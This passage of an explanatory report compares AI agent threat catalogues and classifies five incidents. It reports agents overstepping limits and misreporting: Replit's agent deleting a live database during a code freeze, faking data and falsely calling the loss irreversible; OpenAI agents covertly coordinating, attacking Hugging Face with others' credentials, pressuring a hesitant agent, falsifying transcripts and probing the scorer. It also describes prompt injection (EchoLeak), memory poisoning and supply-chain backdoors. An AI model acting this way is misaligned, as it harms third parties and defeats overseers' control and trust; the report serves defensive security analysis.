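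The researchers describe the poisoning as a "low-effort" attack, although they had given it the lowest rating for exploitability. Both may be right, because adding 20 records is easy for someone who can edit the file but hard for anyone else. The researchers edited it by hand, so they measured the damage after an attacker has gained access but didn't test how an attacker would gain it.

The attack is also difficult to classify. Zambare and colleagues put it under knowledge base poisoning, but it closely resembles their example of memory manipulation, an altered history of alerts. Classified as memory manipulation, it would have scored 12. Its effect was resource exhaustion, which has a score of 27.

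The other eight threats remained predictions. Multi-agent exploitation scored 18, but the prototype ran in a single-node environment that could not show how several distributed agents would behave. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that some of the agent's decisions, such as when to escalate an alert, follow simple preset rules, so the results may not carry over to agents that leave more to the model.

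### Would a team find more threats with a catalogue?

Zambare and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO is viable for mapping and scoring threats in practice. Their tests show that the prototype has two weaknesses, but an engineer with only a diagram might also have asked what happens under heavy traffic or if someone edits the history file. To find out whether MAESTRO helped, a second team would have had to analyse the same agent with STRIDE or without a catalogue. Independent raters would also have had to assign the layers and scores without seeing the first team's answers.

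In a stronger experiment, researchers could give several teams a diagram of the same agent and randomly assign each team to work with or without a catalogue. To score the results, they would need a separate list of the agent's real weaknesses, preferably from skilled attackers who had tested it without the catalogue. A list drawn from the catalogue itself would favour the teams that had it.

Suppose an agent has twenty known weaknesses. A typical team without a catalogue reports twelve threats, nine of them real, and a typical team with one reports thirty, twelve of them real. The catalogue raises the share of weaknesses found from 45% to 60%, but it also raises the number of false leads from three to eighteen. If each false lead takes half a day to rule out, the team spends an extra seven and a half days to find three more weaknesses. That time would be well spent on an agent that can empty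 a bank account, but perhaps not on one that books meeting rooms.

A catalogue could also make a team worse at finding weaknesses that the catalogue omits. People may feel that they have finished when they reach the end of a list, whereas without one they would have to keep thinking. An experiment could test for this by including several omitted weaknesses, such as a wrong assumption about which of two agents checks the bank details.

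### From memory poisoning to a control

OWASP labels each measure in its six playbooks as proactive (prevention), reactive (response) or detective (monitoring). The introduction to the playbooks gives their number as five.

The table applies five measures from the playbook on memory poisoning (T1) to the false note about the timber merchant's bank. The forger planted the note in April to divert a payment in June.

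| OWASP's label | OWASP's measure | A version for the invoice agent | Effect on the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Restrict lasting memory to trusted sources | Refuse to save account numbers that arrive by email | Keeps it out |
| Proactive | Limit how long the agent keeps memories | Delete notes after 30 days | Removes it before June |
| Reactive | Flag unusually frequent changes to memory | Alert the team to more than 50 new notes in a day | None, because there is only one note |
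| Reactive | Return to an earlier validated state | Restore the memory from a March snapshot | Removes it, along with later genuine notes |
| Detective | Track where stored knowledge came from | Attach the sender and date to every note | Helps the team find it and others like it |

Several of these measures have drawbacks. Deleting notes after 30 days would also remove the genuine note from March about delivery charges, so the agent would start querying correct invoices. Restoring a snapshot is more drastic. If the agent saves 40 notes a week and the team discovers the fraud nine weeks later, the team would lose about 360 notes to remove the forged one. With a record of each note's source, the team could delete only the notes that came from the forger's address.

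OWASP also recommends "probabilistic truth-checking", in which software estimates whether a new entry agrees with trusted sources. This could help with a vague claim, such as a note that a supplier usually delivers late. It is unnecessarily weak for a bank account number, which can be checked exactly against the supplier register.

The labels are a rough guide to who should carry out each measure. OWASP labels limits on the use of unverified information as detective, although they prevent the agent from acting on false information. A company that assigned all the detective measures to its monitoring staff would be asking them to change software that the developers control.

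The playbook still leaves some decisions to the team. A developer or an auditor can't apply "Enforce memory content validation" until somebody decides which content is valid. For the furniture maker, a usable control might be a rule that the memory store rejects any account number missing from the supplier register. The lead developer would be responsible for the rule, and the team would test it every month by trying to save 50 false notes and 50 genuine ones. The test needs genuine notes because a control can block attacks by blocking almost everything, as the owner-approval rule did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

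### The AIUC-1 crosswalk

A company that buys an agent can't usually inspect its memory store, so it may ask for a certificate instead. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, as covering data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks. These headings describe qualities buyers want or harms they fear, rather than parts of the agent.

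A crosswalk lists which items in one document correspond to which items in another. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), released on 25 May, links the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard to the ten risks in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A company with an AIUC-1 certificate can look up which agent risks its controls relate to, and a security team worried about memory poisoning can look up the relevant requirements.

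OWASP also identified eight areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. It singles out five subjects:

- the identity of agents
- containment of an agent while it runs
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- attestation of the supply chain, meaning evidence of where components came from
- controls on schemas, the formats that data must follow.

Most of these gaps concern how an agent is built, which a standard arranged around privacy or reliability could easily treat too briefly. The component list is therefore useful for finding places where an auditor might have no requirement to check. As OWASP describes it, the comparison covers only gaps in AIUC-1. An analyst could also check which AIUC-1 requirements have no counterpart in the Top 10, and societal risks would be an obvious place to start.

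For certification, BSI audits a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, and the scheme combines this audit with adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent. An audit can establish that the furniture maker has a rule about saving account numbers and follows it. The attacks can provide some evidence that the rule works, but how much depends on the testers' skill, as NIST's hijacking tests showed.

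Buyers have little experience with the AIUC-1 certificate so far. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, who has written about compliance certifications since the older SAS 70 standard, expects each new one to take several cycles to settle, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask harder questions. He places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

### Agents in a framework for banks

Financial firms have a catalogue from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, whose members share software and guidance. Its AI governance framework originally covered systems that look up documents and answer questions. In October 2025, the infrastructure company Tetrate (2025) announced an expansion to agents, with a new reference architecture and six more pairs of risks and mitigations. Like OWASP's catalogue, the expanded framework combines a diagram of the system with a list of risks.

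FINOS (2025) released the additions as version 2.0 the following month. The new threats included memory poisoning, lasting compromise of an agent, leaks of a model's reasoning and tampering with parts from suppliers. FINOS wants firms to enforce the mitigations in running software as well as in written policy. For the invoice agent, that would mean a program that rejects the forger's note, since a written policy alone would not stop it.

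Version 3 of the broader framework, which FINOS (2026) dated 26 October, groups risks as operational, security or regulatory rather than by component. A bank usually has different departments for these, so the grouping helps it decide who should respond. The grouping also separates threats that OWASP keeps together. OWASP puts resource overload under tools, next to hostile code, while FINOS covers an agent that makes too many calls to outside services under model availability, which is an operational risk.

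The operational group in the FINOS framework also includes bias and discrimination, with examples such as lower credit scores for applicants from underserved communities. OWASP's agent lists have no such entry. A bank using the FINOS framework would therefore have a reason to check how an agent treats loan applicants, even if all the agent's components were secure.

FINOS links its catalogue to more than a dozen laws, standards and supervisory rules, including OWASP's agent list and two NIST publications, AI 600-1 and SP 800-53. NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI, sorts risks mainly by consequence, with entries such as harmful bias and loss of data privacy, while NIST SP 800-53 groups controls into families such as access control and incident response. An overlay is NIST's term for a set of these controls selected and adapted for a particular purpose.

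An overlay for the invoice agent would have to account for how agents work. A team that began with access control would ask who may write to the agent's memory, and might correctly answer that only the agent may. The team could then record the control as satisfied, even though the agent would still save the forger's note.

### What a link in a crosswalk establishes

In July 2026, the FINOS page that maps its framework to OWASP's agent Top 10 listed six of the ten entries. It omitted tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. FINOS's mitigations still include a least-privilege framework for agents, which limits the damage from abused permissions. A missing link can therefore mean either that a control is missing or that nobody has recorded the connection.

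The presence of a link can also mislead. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) appeared one day after the Top 10 and claimed mitigation coverage for all ten risks. The company may well have had suitable products already, since many of the risks were familiar. A vendor can match products to headings in a day, but testing how many attacks those products stop takes much longer. If one company's controls stop 90% of the attacks under each heading and another's stop 30%, both can truthfully report that they cover all ten risks.

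Larger crosswalks make the meaning of each link harder to check. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 possible pairs. The frameworks also differ in kind, so a link may lead to a description of how attackers behave in MITRE ATLAS or to a legal duty in the EU AI Act. OWASP offers the crosswalk for assessing gaps and building a compliance programme. It can save a company weeks of reading, but the company still has to judge whether the linked text deals with the problem in its own agent.

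Links also become less reliable when a team follows several in a row. Memory poisoning might be linked to a requirement to protect stored data, which another framework might link to encryption. Each step is reasonable by itself, but encryption protects the memory store from outsiders who try to read or alter it directly. It wouldn't prevent the poisoning in the invoice example, because the agent would encrypt the forger's note along with all the others.

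A crosswalk also cannot reveal a harm that neither document names. The furniture maker's agent, for example, pays small workshops as late as their contracts allow. Even if the company linked a working control to each of OWASP's seventeen threats, an auditor working from those links would have no reason to ask about the late payments.

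## Single incidents classified by component and by harm

Unlike a crosswalk, which compares one document with another, classifying real incidents tests a catalogue against events that nobody designed to suit it. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 serve as examples here: a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a sabotaged update to Amazon's coding agent, a Replit agent's deletion of a database, a backdoor in a software package called LiteLLM, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OWASP has published the headings it assigns to the first three. The other two have to be classified under the OWASP headings whose definitions fit best.

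### EchoLeak and a request for a summary

EchoLeak is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside a company's email and documents. In a variant of the attack that Sotiropoulos describes, an outsider sends the company an email with an instruction hidden in the thread, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise that thread. Copilot instead follows the hidden instruction, collecting earlier emails and attachments and sending them out of the company. Sotiropoulos calls this a zero-click attack, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything from the attacker, although in his version the employee does have to ask for the summary.

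The attack enters through the email, which Copilot reads into its short-term memory. It then changes the agent's plan and ends with the use of a tool that can send messages. Copilot uses the victim's permissions throughout, so permission checks alone would not stop the attack. The harm is a leak of confidential data, which affects the company and anyone whose salary or home address was in the emails.

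Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak as goal hijack (ASI01). This is reasonable because the attack depends on changing the agent's goal, but a defender could also stop it at the email or the sending tool. In a table of agent types, Sotiropoulos lists three risks to concentrate on for embedded assistants such as Copilot: goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and misplaced human trust. He leaves out tool misuse, although EchoLeak needs a tool to send the data out.

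The same table rates the complexity of these assistants' risk as low because it is limited to manipulation and data leaks. That may describe the software fairly, but the size of the loss depends on what is in the mailbox. A company in the middle of a merger could lose more through Copilot than through a much more complex agent.

EchoLeak is easier to classify by harm. In the MIT repository it belongs under loss of privacy, whichever component the analyst thinks mattered most. But that heading doesn't show whether anyone's privacy was lost. According to the security vendor WitnessAI, Microsoft gave the flaw a public number, CVE-2025-32711, and fixed it on its own servers after disclosure. Sotiropoulos names no company that lost data. A harm index therefore needs to record whether the harm happened or was only possible. Otherwise, a flaw that researchers reported in time will look the same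 as a theft.

### The sabotaged Amazon Q update

Amazon Q is a coding agent that developers can install as an extension to the code editor VS Code. OWASP describes how an attacker got a destructive prompt into the extension's GitHub repository. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly published the altered code as version 1.84.0, and OWASP says the update affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt failed to run as the attacker intended.

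The security vendor Cycode reports that the extension has more than 950,000 installs. Both figures may be right, because many people who have an extension won't install every new version in the short time it is available. Neither figure measures how many machines were damaged, which an insurer would want to know.

The attack entered through a supplier's code, passed into a published update and then into developers' agents, and was meant to make the agents' tools erase files, which would have harmed the developers. Instead, they probably lost only the time they spent checking their machines and replacing the update, while Amazon lost some of their trust.

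OWASP's threat document of December 2025 classifies the incident as supply chain compromise (T17). In the announcement of the Top 10 that month, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of tool misuse (ASI02), in which agents use legitimate tools for destructive ends. Their wording suggests that something was destroyed, which doesn't match the threat document's account.

### Replit's deleted database

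The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports that Replit's coding agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code while Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it. The agent deleted a production database that was in live use and made up data that hid the error. WitnessAI adds that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also wrongly claimed that the earlier state could not be restored, which delayed the recovery.

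Nobody attacked the agent. OWASP says that it hallucinated a fake database and deleted the real one, while Sotiropoulos says that it hallucinated a maintenance task. On either account, the fault began in the model's planning, so there was no point at which hostile input entered. The failure spread from the plan to a tool that could delete the database, and then to the false reports that the user read.

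The monitor's entry is the only one of the three that classifies the incident by harm. It lists data loss and business disruption, which is more useful to a customer than either of OWASP's headings. But it also describes the data loss as permanent, which is a different harm from a delayed recovery. The entry is dated 19 July 2025, within days of the event, and the OECD marks the summary as AI-generated. A harm label can become outdated as quickly as a component label when more facts emerge.

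It is unclear even who suffered the loss. Sotiropoulos calls the database Replit's own, whereas the OECD's account suggests that it belonged to Lemkin's project. The component heading would be the same either way, but the difference is essential to a harm record because a customer who lost data might have a claim against Replit.

As with Amazon Q, OWASP's two documents classify the Replit failure differently, one as supply chain compromise and the other as rogue agents (ASI10). Supply chain compromise is a poor fit because OWASP defines it as adversaries compromising upstream components, such as prompts, plugins or framework updates, and none of the causes OWASP gives for the failure involves a compromised supplier. All three causes concern how the agent was set up: too little separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (a closed environment that limits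 what software can reach), and prompts that ran without validation.

The rogue-agent heading fits better, but imperfectly. Sotiropoulos's short definition covers compromised or malicious agents, and Replit's agent was neither. His longer explanation also covers agents that become misaligned and act on their own, which fits the Replit case.

The closest heading in OWASP's threat document would be misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7). OWASP distinguishes this threat from hallucination because it comes from advanced reasoning rather than random error. An analyst who applied the definition strictly would include only the false reports that followed the deletion, and would have to put the deletion itself, which began with a hallucination, under another entry in the same list.

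### Why two incidents have two headings each

The supply chain label for Replit is probably a mistake. It does not match OWASP's definition, and Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 do not include supply chain among the headings for tools such as Replit that build software from a user's description. The five headings they list are goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution, misplaced human trust and rogue agents.

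Applying the supply chain label to every faulty product would make it too broad to help anyone find a compromised update. The label can be defended from the customer's side, since to Lemkin the agent was a supplier's product, and OWASP's summary of T17 covers components that are vulnerable or otherwise harmful. But by that reasoning, every failure of a bought agent is a supply chain failure, and EchoLeak would have to move there too, since Microsoft supplies Copilot.

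Both headings for the Amazon Q incident are correct. Supply chain describes how the hostile prompt arrived, and tool misuse describes what the attacker wanted the agent to do with it. OWASP acknowledges the overlap, since its entry on tool misuse refers readers to the supply chain entry in its older Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also introduce each incident in the announcement with "e.g.", which suggests that they were illustrating a risk rather than permanently assigning the incident to one heading.

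Still, the fact that an incident can fit several categories explains only why both labels are possible, not why each document uses the one it does. The Top 10 has a supply chain entry, ASI04, for which Sotiropoulos and colleagues picked a different incident, so they didn't place this one under tool misuse for lack of a supply chain category. They also call the revised threat document "synchronised" with the Top 10, so a reader would expect the same incident to appear under matching headings.

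OWASP has no rule for choosing which category an incident belongs in. If it always filed incidents by entry point, Amazon Q would be T17 in one list and ASI04 in the other, and if it always filed them by the action the agent takes, Amazon Q would be T2 and ASI02. Either rule would make the two documents agree. Currently, a company that tallied only Amazon Q and Replit would count two supply chain incidents from the threat document and none from the announcement, so its budget for checking suppliers might depend on which document it used.

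The simplest remedy would be to give each incident a main label for its entry point and further labels for the agent's action and the consequence. Analysts would still disagree about cases such as Replit, where the fault starts inside the agent, but readers could see which label they disagreed about. Readers could also count incidents by entry point without mixing in incidents sorted by outcome.

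### The same permissions with and without an attacker

OWASP's case for joint work on safety and security gives a reason to include Replit's database failure in a security catalogue, even though no attacker was involved. As Help Net Security reports it, OWASP argues that the permissions behind the failure are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection.

The argument is strong when the damage depends on a permission. Suppose a coding agent does 10,000 jobs a year and mistakenly deletes production data in one of every 5,000. Attackers also try to make it delete data 50 times a year and succeed 2% of the time. On average, that makes two accidental deletions a year and one caused by an attack. A perfect filter for hostile text would prevent only the deletion caused by an attack, while removing the agent's permission to delete production data would prevent all three.

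According to Help Net Security, the agent Lemkin was using also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. Neither act requires permission to delete anything. An agent that can only read a database and talk to its user can still give false information about the backups. The remedy is for a person or a separate program to test the backups.

Whether an incident was an attack or a mistake also affects what the company has to do afterwards. After an attack, it has to check what else the attacker reached and replace any stolen keys, whereas after a mistake it has to work out which other tasks could lead the model into the same error. The record should therefore state whether there was an attacker, even where the permissions are the same.

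### LiteLLM and the boundary of the system

LiteLLM is a package that connects software to language models, and dozens of agent frameworks rely on it. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 an autonomous attack bot stole the credential that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. The bot reached the credential through a compromised build system at another company, Aqua Security. It then published two versions with a backdoor on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They stayed there for three hours, during which users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times.

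Anyone who installed the package would classify the attack as a supply chain compromise, under both T17 and ASI04. For LiteLLM's developers, it also involved a stolen credential, which OWASP would put closer to identity. Both descriptions are right, because an analyst has to choose whose system to draw before classifying the attack by component. The attack path crosses at least four systems: Aqua's build system, LiteLLM's publishing account, the agent framework, and the agent that a customer runs.

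The harm is harder to state than the entry point. Download counts don't show how many people were harmed, because an automated build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times for one company, while one download could end up in a product with thousands of users. Help Net Security doesn't say how many machines the backdoor damaged or what data it took, so a harm index could record at most that a large number of people were exposed. Many of them may never have heard of LiteLLM, since it came inside a framework they had chosen for other reasons. For them, the component label is more useful than the harm label. OWASP's advice for T17 includes keeping a list of an agent's software parts, and a furniture maker with such a list could find out in minutes whether its invoice agent contained the affected versions.

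A rule to wait 24 hours before installing any new version would also have kept this backdoor out, because it was online for only three hours. Help Net Security also describes postmark-mcp, a tool package whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that stole data. The rule would keep out a change like that only if somebody else found it within the 24 hours.

According to Help Net Security, the attacking bot needed no human direction after somebody launched it. OWASP's supply chain heading does not capture this, because it describes the victim's agent rather than the attacker's. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, but in the LiteLLM incident both did.

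### A message board that no designer had drawn

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that some of the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

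According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says that the events did not affect its own customers' data. Neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer had any part in the test.

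No outsider provoked any of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents couldn't solve a task legitimately, they looked for other ways to get a passing score, and OpenAI says that training had earlier reinforced some similar behaviour.

This incident was an outside attack on Hugging Face and a failure of OpenAI's own agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Parts of the incident match at least five of OWASP's seventeen threats. The agents broke rules to reach a goal (T7), acted together outside normal monitoring (T13), used other people's credentials (T9), and gained administrator rights (T3). Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions (T8). METR found such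 falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

None of those headings covers the most important fact, that the agents could communicate with each other. The designers' diagram showed the agents as separate boxes with no line between them. A team at OpenAI answering honestly would therefore have said no to OWASP's sixth question, about reliance on other agents, and dropped the three threats under it. The closest of these, communication poisoning (T12), concerns false messages in a legitimate channel, whereas these agents often sent accurate messages through a channel that should not have existed. Authenticating messages, OWASP's main countermeasure for T12, would have helped the agents trust one another without closing the channel.

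A catalogue that starts from a known architecture has no place for such a channel until somebody finds it, and even then finding it may not be enough. OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack began to form. In early July, heavy agent activity took down the shared service. The security team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. They had dealt with an overloaded component and misused privileges, both of which have headings in OWASP's list. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

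A reviewer could have looked for the channel without knowing that it existed. Checking every pair of agents would be impractical, because 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs. It is much quicker to list the services that agents share and check whether each one lets an agent leave something that another can read. This method uses the component diagram but treats a shared service as a possible connection even if nobody built it as one. It would also catch the poisoned office files that can spread an attack between separate users' assistants.

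OpenAI's response relies partly on isolation and partly on monitoring what the models write as they reason. Monitoring can work without a complete diagram of the system, because if an agent writes that it has found other agents, it reveals the channel between them. But monitoring relies on accurate records, and agents that research how to alter their own transcripts could make those records unreliable.

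A list organised by harm would have been more useful for finding the line missing from the designers' diagram. The MIT repository has subdomains for multi-agent risks and for AI goals that conflict with human ones, and these apply whatever the diagram shows. A reader who started from them might have asked what would happen if the agents began to cooperate, but neither subdomain would have led that reader to a service for installing software.

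### How the account of the motive changed

Classification also depends on when the analyst reads about an incident. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and that they may not have considered this cheating. Four weeks later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores.

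METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, and another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. An analyst relying on the July account might have classified the incident as a misunderstanding about the limits of a test, but after the August reports, misaligned behaviour is the better label. The motive is not entirely settled, because OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver.

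METR's evidence is unusually good for a case of this kind, but it has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of what happened in May comes from OpenAI alone.

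### What five cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a category is missing or ambiguous. If a threat list has no place for an unplanned channel between agents, the Hugging Face incident shows the gap, however many other incidents fit the list. Similarly, the two labels for Amazon Q show that OWASP's headings can overlap in practice.

These five incidents can't show how common such problems are. Two of them have conflicting OWASP headings. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all agent incidents with such conflicts would run from about 5% to 85%. The sample is far from random, since all five incidents are famous and OWASP chose three of them because they made vivid examples. Public incident totals aren't enough for a usable estimate, which would require at least two people to separately classify every failure at a group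 of companies over a fixed period.

The table gives OWASP's own component headings for the first three incidents and the closest match for the others. The harm headings are the nearest domains in the MIT repository. The repository has no subdomain for a company's lost data, so the Replit incident has to go under AI system failures. The Hugging Face incident is also there, although a deleted database and a break-in at another company are very different harms.

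| Incident | Entry point | Path | Harm and bearer | Heading by component | Heading by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Text in an email | Short-term memory, plan, sending tool | Possible leak of confidential data; the company and people named in its emails | Goal hijack (ASI01) | Privacy and security |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Supplier's code repository | Published update, developer's agent, its tools | Possible loss of files; developers | Supply chain (T17) and tool misuse (ASI02) | Privacy and security |
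| Replit, 2025 | None from outside; the agent's own plan | Plan, database tool, false reports to the user | Lost data and disruption; probably the customer | Supply chain (T17) and rogue agents (ASI10) | AI system failures |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen credential for the developers; package update for users | Build system, publishing account, agent frameworks, users' agents | Exposure to a backdoor; users of the frameworks | Supply chain (T17, ASI04) | Privacy and security, or malicious actors |
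| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None from outside; the agents' own plans | Plans, unsanctioned message board, other people's credentials, outside servers | Private data taken and servers compromised; Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour (T7) and rogue agents (T13, ASI10) | AI system failures |
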